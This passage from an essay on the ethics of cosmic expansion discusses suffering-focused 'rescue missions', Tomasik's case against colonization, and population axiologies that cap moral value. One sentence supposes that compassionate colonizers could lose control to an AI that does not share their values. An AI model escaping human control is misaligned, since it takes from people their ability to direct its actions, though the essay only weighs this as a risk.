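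But even then it can delay the wait. It could enclose some of the background radiation in a large insulated container, creating a store of energy at a different temperature from its own matter. An engine running between the two could erase more bits without releasing heat into the open sky. The civilization could keep doing this until it ran out of matter to build with. Bennett and colleagues conclude that it has no reason to sleep until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the differences within it. The cooling sky gives it an extra reason to expand, because even inert matter becomes useful.

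The argument also covers activities other than computing, such as sculpting galaxies, if the loss of negentropy to friction limits them. A computer that takes twice as long over each step loses half as much negentropy to friction. This gives a civilization a reason to work slowly, but it could start doing so today.

Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized the hypothesis fairly, but he and his co-authors don't seem to have published a reply. They could reply that the objection assumes ideal engines. Real engines would leak some heat into the background at today's temperature, and each leak would reduce the civilization's later gain. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model leaves out the finite size of atoms and the limited number of photons within reach, and that the shortage of photons could undermine both arguments. Still, the hypothesis requires that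 a civilization have a strong reason to sleep now, and the objection removes the reason Sandberg and his co-authors gave.

### Quiet civilizations with large appetites

A sleeping civilization would be quiet, but its wants would not be satiable. The sleepers Sandberg and colleagues imagine want so much computation that they would wait over a trillion years for it. The comfortable civilization would gain almost nothing from such a wait, even if its members became computer minds.

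Suppose a hundred billion such minds each performed 10¹⁷ operations per second, Bostrom's estimate for a human mind, and every operation erased one bit. At the Landauer limit and today's background temperature, a trillion years of thought would take about 9×10²⁴ joules. The Sun gives off that much in about a fiftieth of a second, so waiting for a colder universe would save the civilization at most that much sunlight.

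On the same assumptions, these minds could last 10³⁴ years on the energy in half the Sun's mass. The comfortable civilization, with its present bodies and economy, would need 18 billion Suns. A single star may be enough for people who want to last as long as matter does, if they are willing to live as extremely efficient computers. A civilization that wants to keep its houses, gardens and bodies has a much stronger reason to gather stars. Engineers may never get close to the Landauer limit, and the minds would have to be conscious for this to count as survival.

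Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that civilizations with bounded values might wait at home, content with what their own surroundings will eventually provide. They consider this risky, because more expansive civilizations may be around. A civilization with bounded values could ignore what its neighbours did with other stars unless it felt threatened. A sleeping civilization that wanted much more would need every star in its territory to still be there when it woke up, so it would leave guards much like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, partly to stop its own members from using the stars early.

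## The view that suffering must be prevented wherever it occurs

A civilization that wants nothing from other stars and fears nobody who lives near them may still care what happens to the creatures there. Suppose it wants nobody to suffer anywhere. This goal is satiable, because the civilization can do no better than zero suffering. But the goal applies everywhere in space, so one planet of suffering animals in a distant galaxy would leave it unmet.

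If S is the total amount of suffering, an outcome has value −S, which can never rise above zero. Settling a lifeless system adds nothing, while ending the suffering on two similar inhabited planets adds twice as much value as ending it on one. A civilization with this view would therefore keep wanting to reach more inhabited planets, as a civilization with linear values keeps wanting more stars, but it would have no more use for anything else than a satisfied civilization does.

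The goal comes from suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness. Gottlieb describes three versions of its best-known member, negative utilitarianism. On the strong version, only suffering counts. On the lexical threshold version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond a certain point. On the weak version, suffering counts for more than happiness. Only the strong version caps value at zero, since on the other two a star full of happy people can still be worth having.

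In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Magnus Vinding (2023) discusses why he used to consider the absence of sentient life tragic. He notes that people who regard such an absence as bad, neutral or ideal will have very different priorities, including whether to push for larger or smaller future populations. Someone who finds nothing tragic in an empty galaxy has no reason to fill it, but may still have a strong reason to check that it is empty, because any sentient beings there might be suffering.

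### Cosmic rescue missions

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering throughout the living world by rewriting genomes, so that animals and people respond to gradients of wellbeing instead of pain. On his website, HedWeb, he answers the objection that this would oblige humanity to spread through the universe as fast as it practically could, and he accepts much of it. He thinks utilitarians anywhere ought to improve the lives of all sentient beings they can reach, if technology allows it. Others have designed self-replicating probes for exploration or settlement, and he would use them for a "mercy mission".

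Pearce allows one case in which the duty to prevent suffering would not extend beyond Earth. If the rest of the accessible universe holds no life, or nothing more sentient than microbes, humanity will have fulfilled that duty once Earth is free of suffering.

He thinks suffering may well exist elsewhere. Early life anywhere probably needs carbon and liquid water, and for an animal that has to move around and stay alive, pleasure and pain are an efficient way to encode what to seek and what to avoid. Natural selection could therefore have produced them more than once. He also admits that nobody knows how life began, and that its origin may have required a very unlikely chain of events.

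The duty to prevent suffering would be limited to Earth only if the chain of events leading to sentient life were extremely unlikely. Suppose sentient life arises around one star in a trillion. The Milky Way would then have about a one-in-three chance of containing another inhabited system, and the 10²¹ to 10²³ stars in Ord's affectable universe would include between one billion and 100 billion inhabited systems. Earth would probably be alone only if the figure were closer to one star in 10²².

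Pearce expects rescuers to reach only our galaxy and perhaps the local supercluster, because cosmic expansion puts the rest out of range. His estimate seems too low, since even the slowest of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies.

The objection that Pearce answers also suggests leaving the work to others. If many civilizations exist, some are probably more advanced than humanity and better able to carry out rescues. But if they all reasoned this way, each would wait for another to act. Pearce replies that we have found no sign of other civilizations, so the job probably falls to us.

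### Surveying, rescuing and guarding

To prevent all suffering, a civilization would first have to find it. Telescopes might find planets with oxygen in their air, but they can't show whether anything there is in pain, so the civilization would have to send probes. Pearce estimates that a project covering the galaxy's 400 billion stars would take millions or perhaps tens of millions of years. The probes would need little energy compared with the Sun's output. If a ten-kilogram probe went to each star at 10% of light speed, their combined kinetic energy would be about 1.8×10²⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in under five seconds. Even if launch losses and braking fuel multiplied this by a hundred, the total would be less than eight minutes of the Sun's output.

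Rescue is much harder than surveying. In the conference slides *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, Pearce (2025) considers human spaceflight unrealistic and gives the task to AI. The machines could either "retire" (phase out) a world's suffering animals or "reprogram" them. Pearce calls retirement politically unacceptable. His plan for Earth shows how much reprogramming involves. Contraceptives and gene drives (engineered genes that spread through wild populations) would replace starvation and predators as limits on animal numbers. Predators would become plant-eaters, animals would inherit gene variants that dull pain, and AI would watch every cubic metre of the biosphere.

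The machines would also have to recognize suffering. Pearce believes that digital computers can't be conscious. If so, the probes will never suffer, but they will also have no experience of what they are looking for. He asks what physical signature identifies a suffering creature but does not answer. With the wrong test, the probes could miss suffering across a whole planet, or spend a million years trying to help things that feel nothing.

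Once a planet is free of suffering, somebody may have to keep it that way. Animals took several billion years to appear on Earth after life began, so a probe at a planet of microbes could wait a million years between checks. But cruel colonizers could arrive and start causing suffering within decades, so guarding against them takes constant attention.

The effort depends on how common sentient life is. In the table below, each of the Milky Way's 400 billion systems has a guard that uses a kilowatt. Caring for each inhabited planet takes another 2×10¹³ watts, the power humanity uses today. Both power figures are invented for illustration.

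| Share of systems with sentient life | Inhabited systems | Systems visited | Power for guards | Power for rescue | Total compared with the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 billion | 4×10¹⁴ watts | 0 | one trillionth |
| One in a billion | 400 | 400 billion | 4×10¹⁴ watts | 8×10¹⁵ watts | 20 trillionths |
| One in a million | 400,000 | 400 billion | 4×10¹⁴ watts | 8×10¹⁸ watts | 20 billionths |
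| One in a thousand | 400 million | 400 billion | 4×10¹⁴ watts | 8×10²¹ watts | 20 millionths |
| All | 400 billion | 400 billion | 4×10¹⁴ watts | 8×10²⁴ watts | 2% |

A civilization that holds this view has to visit every system, even if it finds nothing. Rescue takes more power than guarding once about 20 systems have inhabitants. In the most demanding case, with a suffering biosphere around every star, the work takes 2% of one star's light. If each planet needed a thousand times as much care, the total would be the light of 20 stars out of 400 billion, while a total utilitarian would want the light of all of them.

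From far away, a galaxy under this kind of care would look untouched, like one full of Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, but the difference would be obvious to the inhabitants of a rescued planet. Animals on Earth still starve and eat one another, which is evidence that no such civilization has reached us. If anyone is watching, they either object to interfering or do not recognize the animals' suffering.

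### How expansion could add suffering

Some of the people most worried about suffering think humanity should not be eager to colonize space. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) estimates a 70% chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevented. The number is Tomasik's personal judgment, and it leaves out any happiness that colonization would create.

Tomasik calls rescue missions a nice idea but sees several problems. Nobody has found any extraterrestrials, and most of those that exist may be something like bacteria or plants. People might also refuse to support the missions, since environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone and others might not want to use the energy unless they could mine the planets.

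Spreading suffering would be easier, because more planets could support life than already have it, and launching capsules of microbes is simpler than redesigning an ecosystem. Tomasik (2014) describes people who want to spread life, such as the chemist Michael Mautner, who proposes filling the galaxy with as much of it as possible, measured in kilograms of living matter multiplied by the years it lasts. This goal is as universal as Pearce's but is limited only by the available resources. Tomasik objects that new ecosystems would probably bring predators, disease and early death. He considers digital life a larger danger, because future people might simulate wild animals for research or entertainment in enough detail that the animals suffered.

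His strongest argument is about energy. Even if every planet within reach contained suffering animals and humanity were committed to helping them, he would still expect colonization to increase total suffering, because life on a planet uses only a tiny part of its star's energy and a civilization could use most of it. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If colonists used all of a star's light to run minds, they would cause more suffering than a planet like Earth contains, unless those minds suffered less than one 2.2-billionth as much per unit of energy as the planet's animals do per unit of sunlight it receives.

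This view is an argument against using the stars, and a rescue mission that only watches for suffering and relieves it would leave nearly all of their light unused. But the mission might not stay that limited, because its network of self-copying machines around every star would give a later faction most of what it needed to settle the galaxy.

Let f be the share of visited systems whose suffering the mission ends, e the chance that a visited system is later heavily used, and k the suffering in a heavily used system as a multiple of the suffering on a planet like Earth. Expansion reduces suffering if f is greater than e × k. If minds running on a star's full output suffered a millionth as much per unit of energy as Earth's animals do, k would be about 2,200. With one inhabited system in a million, expansion would then reduce suffering only if e was below one in 2.2 billion. If every system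 were inhabited, the limit on e would rise to one in 2,200.

Whether computers can suffer therefore matters a great deal. If Pearce is right that they can't, k is close to zero for digital settlers, and the main danger is people who spread biological life. If Tomasik is right to worry about programs that suffer, k could be very large, and the mission would need machines more trustworthy than any yet built.

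Gottlieb is more optimistic about future suffering. He argues that much of it is a by-product of getting what people want cheaply, as in factory farming, and that better technology could remove the by-product. He adds that settlers would have a strong incentive to develop meat grown without animals because raising livestock in space would be very impractical. But people have already noticed the suffering in his example and can avoid it without giving anything up. Suffering inside a useful program might go unnoticed, and preventing it might mean giving something up.

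Gottlieb also observes that more people will almost inevitably mean more total suffering, but he doesn't consider that alone a catastrophe. Under strong negative utilitarianism, the increase in suffering is a loss no matter how happy the people are.

### Who would come instead

The comparison changes if others would colonize space anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, suggest that if humanity disappeared, extraterrestrials or another species that evolved on Earth might colonize this part of the universe. They expect human values to be closer to what we would want on reflection than alien values are. If so, even someone who expects human colonization to be bad should consider the probable alternative worse.

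Tomasik calculates how likely alien colonization must be for compassionate humans to reduce suffering by colonizing space first. Suppose that alien colonization causes one unit of suffering and compassionate human colonization causes half a unit. Going first is better only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But compassionate people may lose control to ruthless competitors or to an AI that doesn't share their values. If the chance of this is 50% and the result is as bad as alien colonization, human colonization causes 0.75 units on average, so the chance that aliens would otherwise come must be above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that they would.

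Tomasik's calculation assumes that humans would settle the stars they claimed. A force that only blocked other colonizers would cause almost no suffering as long as it kept its values. If Q is the chance that it loses them and becomes as harmful as the aliens, sending it is worthwhile when P, the chance that cruel colonizers are on the way, is greater than Q. A civilization that was 99% sure its guards would keep their values would need P to be only slightly above 1%. With his even chance of losing control, P would have to be above 50%.

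Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that future people might find ways to relieve suffering already in the universe. They think this benefit could outweigh the expected harm of humanity's survival, even for people who care mostly about preventing bad things. Vinding (2015), in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, rejects withdrawal, arguing that humanity must engage with the world to minimize suffering. Extinction would end human suffering but leave nobody from Earth to help anyone else.

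The civilization could wait until it understood the risks better. Delay means more years of suffering on every inhabited planet, but a failed rescue can leave the universe worse than if nobody had gone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that postponing the decision helps only if the people who eventually make it are wiser and kinder than we are, since reckless or malicious successors would not choose to stay home.

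Tomasik thinks colonization will probably do harm, but he doesn't try to stop it. Preventing it would take extreme measures, and he expects the people who develop the technology to end up with most of the power. He would accept their expansion in return for safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife or creating simulations that suffer.

### Whether a rescue could wrong the rescued

Painlessly killing every animal on a planet would end all suffering there as surely as reprogramming them would. If only suffering counts, the quicker method looks better. This is a version of the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, that it would favour destroying the world. The philosopher Knutsson replies that similar arguments against traditional utilitarianism are at least as persuasive. For example, a total utilitarian might have to kill a planet's inhabitants if happier creatures could replace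 them. This reply doesn't make either result acceptable, and a rescuer who wants to avoid both needs a rule against killing as well as a goal.

Reprogramming raises a different worry, because the animals can't consent to it and a species that no longer hunts or fears anything may have lost much of what it was. Pearce expects ecologists and conservatives to oppose the idea strongly even on Earth. He answers that people already interfere with nature on a huge scale, so they can only choose whether to do so kindly. He also compares the case to a drowning toddler, whom we would rescue although we can't know what the child will grow up to do. That is a good reply to the objection that we can't predict the results of intervening, but rescuing a child doesn't change the child's nature the way reprogramming would change an animal's.

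Pearce answers an objection in which aliens who share his goals but are wiser than humanity decide that the best way to end suffering is to eliminate life on Earth. The objection concludes that we should trust their judgment. Pearce says only that such aliens might take over responsibility from a junior civilization. Few people would accept the aliens' decision, and a civilization that would refuse it has reason to ask permission before intervening wherever it finds somebody who can answer.

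If the civilization had to ask inhabitants before intervening, some suffering would continue wherever they refused. The civilization would still expand almost as far, because its probes would have to visit every system to find out whom to ask.

### Other goals with no boundary

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the cosmic nature preserve some environmentalists favour would also suit some suffering-focused views. It would prevent settlers from spreading misery but do nothing for creatures already suffering inside it. A civilization would also need guards who could stop anyone from settling there.

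A complete catalogue of life is another goal that requires going everywhere but uses almost no resources. It avoids most of the objections to rescue, because a probe can record a species without changing it. But evolution keeps producing new species, so the catalogue could be complete only up to a certain date.

If a civilization wanted to catalogue the universe for readers who stayed at home, it could include only about a tenth of the galaxies within reach, because news from the rest could never get back. Ending suffering doesn't require a report, so a civilization with that goal would have reason to go to the other galaxies too.

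## Whether a ceiling on moral value limits expansion

Some philosophers think that a larger future is better only up to a point. If they are right, the comfortable civilization has a moral reason to stay small as well as a personal one. Its members could argue that their hundred billion good lives already achieve most of the possible value, so little is lost by leaving the other stars empty. Several theories of value include such a limit, but most of them support staying at home less than they seem to.

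### When more people stop counting for more

For an average utilitarian, a bigger population is better only if it is happier on average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives an example in which ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. One option raises all of them to 2. The other creates new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers the second option if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people. An average utilitarian always prefers the first, because adding people at 1.5, however many, cannot raise the average to 2.

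Suppose everyone in the comfortable civilization has a wellbeing of 2. Adding equally happy settlers does not change the average. Settlers at 2.1 raise it to 2.05 if they are as numerous as the people at home, and to 2.09 if they are ten times as numerous, but no number of them could raise it past 2.1.

In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced variable-value views, on which extra lives add value, but less and less of it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed the simplest version in 1989 under the name Theory X′. The name refers to Theory X, the satisfactory theory of population that the philosopher Derek Parfit had challenged others to find. Under Theory X′, the value of a population of N people is its average wellbeing multiplied by g(N), which increases with N but never exceeds a ceiling.

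For example, suppose g(N) is N/(N + 10¹¹) and everyone has a wellbeing of 10. The comfortable civilization, with 10¹¹ people, is then worth 5. Ten such civilizations are worth 9.1 and a thousand are worth 9.99, but the total never reaches 10. A population whose members have a wellbeing of 0.1 is never worth more than 0.1, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow.

The choice of 10¹¹ is arbitrary, though. Tarsney and Thomas point out that g can be almost linear up to any population size, so some variable-value views agree with the total view about every reachable star.

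### The Saturation View

*The Saturation View* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, presents a newer theory that limits the value of similar lives instead of the value of having more lives. MacAskill drafted it from joint work with Tarsney. He thinks the total view's best future, which repeats the most efficient use of resources everywhere, would be impoverished, and concludes that variety is valuable in itself.

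On the Saturation View, the possible kinds of experience form a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each experience casts light on its own spot and those nearby, in proportion to its wellbeing. A spot gets brighter as more light falls on it, but its brightness levels off towards a maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

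The draft includes a toy model with nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer squares are for experiences that are clearly good or bad, and the central square is for those that are barely either. An outer experience divides its wellbeing equally among its own square and all adjacent squares, including diagonal ones. A central experience contributes only to its own square. A square that receives x has a brightness of x/(x + 1), which is always less than 1.

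An experience in the middle of a side reaches six squares, and one in a corner reaches four. A world with only one type of experience is therefore worth less than 6, however many copies it contains. The experiences in a varied world can together reach all nine squares, so its value can approach 9.

Suppose the wellbeing in a world adds up to 48. If it all belongs to one side type, six squares receive 8 each and have a brightness of 8/9, so the world is worth 5.33. If the four corner types have 12 each, every corner square receives 3, every side square 6 and the centre 12. Their brightnesses are 3/4, 6/7 and 12/13 respectively, and adding up all nine squares makes the world worth 7.35.

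| Total wellbeing (value on the total view) | Value if one side type has it all | Value if four corner types share it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 4.8 | 2.67 | 2.97 |
| 48 | 5.33 | 7.35 |
| 480 | 5.93 | 8.80 |

In the top row, variety hardly matters and both values are close to the total view's. In the bottom row, doubling a uniform world's wellbeing to 960 adds only 0.04 to its value if the newcomers are the same type as the existing people, but 2.98 if they are the type on the opposite side of the grid. A civilization in that position would have good reason to fill another star only if the new people were quite unlike its own.

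MacAskill doesn't think we are anywhere near the bottom row. He expects the full theory to behave almost like the total view until populations are vast, for two reasons. The first is that each experience should light only a tiny part of the landscape. He thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of squares, because coming close to the best possible world would intuitively take an immense range of lives. Two small populations would then rarely light the same squares, and when they don't overlap, their combined value is exactly the sum of their separate values.

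The other reason is that brightness should grow almost in proportion to light until a square holds a huge number of similar experiences. A square might need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half its maximum brightness. The curve can also be straighter than x/(x + 1), which is only half as high as a straight line when brightness reaches one half. The draft suggests x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which at that brightness is still within about one part in 10,000 of the line. In the blog post *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill tells his critics that a copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the original.

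His figures are only examples, but they allow a rough estimate of how far a civilization would have to expand before saturation made a difference. Bringing the whole landscape to half brightness takes 10⁶⁰ experiences, because each of its 10²⁴ separate squares needs 10³⁶. At one experience per person per second, ten billion people around each of 10²³ stars, the upper end of Ord's range, would have about 3×10⁵⁰ experiences in ten billion years. If their lives were varied enough, they would have nearly as much reason to settle the last star as a total utilitarian would.

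Computer minds could come much closer to the ceiling. If each star supported 10²⁵ minds, as Bostrom estimates, one star would produce about 3×10⁴² experiences in the same time. The landscape would reach half brightness with about 3×10¹⁷ stars, or about three million large galaxies out of the 20 billion within reach. So even this theory could justify leaving most galaxies alone, but only after a civilization had settled millions of them.

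The theory also makes it more important who the settlers are. MacAskill notes that a future of joyful and diverse lives could still miss most of the possible value if all those lives descended from human ways of living and none resembled the lives of aliens or AIs.

Elliott Thornley objects that replacing a uniform world with a varied one makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake already accepts changes of this kind. He adds that most people would not choose to relive their best moment forever, even if they could never become bored, and that variety may matter across lives as it does within one. That comparison seems weaker for galaxies whose inhabitants will never meet, because a person who has had many different experiences can usually remember some of them, but nobody would experience the variety across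 the galaxies.

### A small step on a curve

Most ceilings on moral value apply to the universe as a whole, and the main argument that they rarely affect what a civilization should do relies on this. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the universe is probably so large, and so likely to contain other civilizations, that anything humanity does will change its total value only slightly. If value approaches its ceiling along a smooth curve, the small stretch humanity can affect is almost straight, so someone who accepts a ceiling should treat each additional star as worth about the same as the last, as a total utilitarian does.

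Suppose that value is R/(R + K), where R counts the stars in good use everywhere and K sets the scale of the ceiling. Others already use B stars well, and a civilization adds R more. The total value rises from B/(B + K) to (B + R)/(B + R + K), and the increase is

K/(B + K) × R/(R + B + K).

The first factor is the same whatever the civilization does, so it can't affect the choice. The second is the original function with B + K in place of K. For a civilization deciding how many stars to settle, the good that exists elsewhere has the same effect as a higher ceiling.

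The table shows the strictest case discussed so far, K = 1, in which a single star would provide half of all possible value if nothing good existed elsewhere. The civilization can reach 10²² stars. The last two columns give the share of its greatest possible gain.

| Stars in good use elsewhere | Share gained from one star | Share gained from 10¹¹ stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | almost 100% |
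| 10¹¹ | one part in 10¹¹ | 50% |
| 10²² | two parts in 10²² | two parts in 10¹¹ |
| 10³⁰ | one part in 10²² | one part in 10¹¹ |
| Linear value, any number | one part in 10²² | one part in 10¹¹ |

With 10³⁰ stars in good use elsewhere, the ceiling barely changes what the civilization should do. It should give up a galaxy for a chance slightly better than one in 10¹¹ of winning every star within reach. Someone who adopted the ceiling to avoid gambles like this would still have to accept most of them.

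A similar result holds for average utilitarianism. Suppose a civilization adds X people with an average wellbeing of x to a universe that already holds Z people with an average of z. The overall average changes by (x − z) × X/(X + Z). If Z is much larger than X, the change is almost proportional to X. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as this background population grows, both average utilitarianism and variable-value views come to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average wellbeing.

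They also calculate how quickly this happens. In their example, ten billion people are alive now at wellbeing 1, and preventing a catastrophe would allow 10¹⁷ future people to live at wellbeing 2. With no background population, an average utilitarian thinks that preventing the catastrophe is twice as valuable as raising everyone alive from 1 to 1.5. With a background of 10¹³ lives at an average wellbeing of zero, it is 4,000 times as valuable. With 10²⁰ such lives, it is 40 million times as valuable, which is almost exactly the ratio on the critical-level view.

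Even without aliens, the animals that have lived on Earth can form a background population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6×10¹⁷ wild mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5×10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. If they count only mammals, and weight them by lifespan and number of brain cells in the cortex, the total is equivalent to about 2×10¹³ human lives.

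These numbers are too small to justify settling the whole reachable universe. If the comfortable civilization lasted a billion years and its members each lived a century, 10¹⁸ people would live around its one star. Against a background of 5×10²⁰ vertebrates, an average utilitarian would count that as only 0.2% of the greatest possible gain. But about 500 such systems would achieve half of it, and 50,000 would achieve 99%. Against the smaller background of 2×10¹³, the home star alone would achieve more than 99.99%.

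The curve could stay nearly straight all the way to 10²² stars only if there were a background of other large civilizations, and nobody knows whether those exist. Tarsney and Thomas likewise find that average utilitarianism closely matches the critical-level view only when the background population is larger than the future population in question.

If aliens exist, their happiness matters as well as their number. An average utilitarian should want more settlers only if they would be happier than the average. If the aliens were happier than our descendants could ever be, each new settlement would lower the average and so, on this view, make the universe worse. Tarsney and Thomas describe a strange consequence. Total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy could breed quintillions of short-lived animals with bland lives and send proof to average utilitarians in the Milky Way. The overall average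 would fall towards zero, and the Milky Way's inhabitants would then have reason to fill their galaxy with people whose lives were barely good.

One way out is to ignore everyone outside the region that a choice can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this makes people who share the same values work against each other. In their example, Ann (their A) must create either a person with a wellbeing of 0, who will be dead when Ben (their B) chooses, or a person at −1, who will still be alive. Ben, who ignores the dead, then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann's person is dead, he chooses the one at 6. If her person is alive at −1, he chooses the three at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann prefers this average of 3.5 to the 3 she would get by creating the person at 0, so she creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed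 by three people at 5.

If the universe is infinite and so is the good elsewhere in it, R/(R + K) has already reached its limit, and no number of new stars can add anything. Forethought's draft has the same problem, because every type of experience may already exist infinitely often somewhere. One possible solution in the draft is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more good experience still adds an infinitesimal amount. An infinite background is simpler for average utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that they should follow the matching critical-level view exactly, as long as the background has a well-defined average.

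The Saturation View depends less on the background than other theories with a ceiling do, because distant lives affect the value of ours only if they resemble ours. If aliens feel nothing like what humans feel, their experiences would fall in other parts of the landscape. The argument from a large background would then not apply, but on MacAskill's figures the curve is almost straight anyway.

### A ceiling on one civilization's contribution

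Someone could keep the ceiling relevant by applying it only to the difference that a civilization makes, which is the kind of ceiling the comfortable civilization needs. With K = 1, the first star would then provide half of all the value that humanity could ever add, whatever aliens were doing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some. It seems irrational to prefer the dominated option.

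Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 100 units of good, with equal probability. One plan adds 10 units either way, for a total of 10 or 110. Another adds 111 units if the universe is empty and destroys 89 if it isn't, for a total of 111 or 11. The second plan is better, because its two equally likely totals are each one unit higher than the first plan's. But with a low ceiling on the difference a civilization makes, the first plan ranks far higher, because adding 111 units counts for little more than adding 10, while destroying 89 counts as a severe loss.

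Someone could reply that a plan which might destroy 89 units of good is worse because people are responsible for what they do. That may be a good principle for judging actions, but it is not a claim about which universe is better. If the ceiling depends on this principle, it limits what a civilization owes others but does not show that the empty stars have little value.

The ceiling must also be low enough for a civilization to come near it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people who accept a ceiling do so because common-sense utopia seems close to ideal. This reason supports a ceiling that a single planetary system can approach.

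### Adding good and bad separately or together

A civilization still has to decide how to count suffering even if there is a low ceiling on the value it can contribute. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two methods. Separate aggregation adds up the good things and applies the ceiling, does the same for the bad things, and subtracts the second result from the first. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling once.

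Suppose one future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another contains 5 units of good and no bad. With the value function x/(x + 1), separate aggregation gives the first 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and the second 0.83, so the smaller future is better. Joint aggregation gives the first 9/10 = 0.9 and the second 0.83, so the larger future is better.

With separate aggregation, where good and bad each have their own ceiling, a civilization can have a positive reason to stop expanding. Let s be the share of its resources that goes into making lives miserable. If it uses N stars, its value is roughly N/(N + 1) − sN/(sN + 1), which is highest when N is 1/√s. If one part in a million produces misery, the best size is 1,000 stars, with a value of 0.998. With a million stars the value falls to 0.5, about the same as with one star, and with 10²² stars it is almost zero. Settling all 10²² would be best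 only if s were below about one part in 10⁴⁴.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use similar numbers to argue that separate aggregation is extremely demanding. Under this view, if one star's worth of resources in the reachable universe went into suffering, the future would lose more than half of its possible value. But this is mainly a problem for a civilization that has already expanded. One that stays small produces less suffering in total, so separate aggregation suits the comfortable civilization better than any other theory in this section.

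The result holds if badness has no ceiling. The civilization's value is then N/(N + 1) − sN. If s is one in a million, the best size is still about 1,000 stars, and a future with more than a million stars is worse than extinction.

There are good reasons to think that badness has no ceiling. If it had one, further suffering would hardly matter in a universe that already contained a great deal. Forethought's draft describes someone who thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. She can choose an act that creates one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If badness has a ceiling and she maximizes expected value, she should do it. MacAskill calls this the problem of "cheap suffering" and considers his theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

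However, a low ceiling on good with no limit on bad leads to another extreme conclusion. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a future in which all of humanity's resources go into suffering. If a good future can be worth little more than a utopia around one star, then suffering across 10²² stars would be about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of that outcome would be enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A civilization could remove most of the danger without dying out by never building a fleet capable of filling the galaxies.

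Joint aggregation avoids these results. As long as a civilization produces more good than bad, each new star increases its value, though by a tiny amount once it is near the ceiling. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that joint aggregation makes value depend on trivial changes. A future in which a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery is worth nothing. Adding a single star with a common-sense utopia would raise it to more than half of all possible value. It is hard to believe that one star matters so much when there are a million galaxies of misery.

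### Not knowing which theory is true

The comfortable civilization can't be sure that any of these theories is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three theories. One is linear, one has a ceiling on good and a floor on bad, and one has a ceiling but no floor. Each theory assigns 1 to the best feasible future and 0 to extinction.

| Outcome | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling, no floor |
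|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A person has to choose between a cautious plan and an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. This resembles the choice between staying near home and settling the galaxies at the risk of spreading misery.

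If we assume, as in the table, that the theories' numbers are directly comparable, the average score is 0.53 for the cautious plan and −333 for the ambitious one. But a theory determines only the ratios between differences in value. Multiplying one column by a thousand would leave that theory's recommendations unchanged while giving it far more influence on the average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try matching the theories in pairs. Each additional unit of suffering is equally bad on the linear theory and the one without a floor, so the worst future should be −10,000 on both. That makes the best future 10,000 on the linear theory. Good futures have the same value on the two theories with a ceiling, so the best future stays at 1 on both. With these values, the cautious plan averages about 170 and the ambitious plan about 1,700. A third method scales the theories so that their values vary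 equally across a fixed range of possible outcomes. On that method, the cautious plan comes out slightly ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a good reason to doubt the direct comparison. Around the 1920s, cosmologists realized that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. On the linear theory, this meant that the best feasible future was more than a billion times better than previously believed. If the best feasible future must always score 1, the value the theory assigns to helping a known number of people would have to fall to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that learning the universe is large should make the linear theory almost irrelevant to everyday choices.

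Forethought's paper on existential risk considers five methods of comparing value across moral theories, including one that assumes all theories agree on how much worse a stubbed toe makes the world. Under all five, the best future is at least as good on a linear theory as on one with a reasonable ceiling. The linear theory therefore tends to have at least as much influence on decisions about good futures, even for someone who thinks it no more likely than its rivals. The choice of method matters most when expansion could lead to something terrible. If a civilization were certain that settling another star could do no harm, the linear theory would favor going and the others would give little reason not to.

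### Falling short without doing wrong

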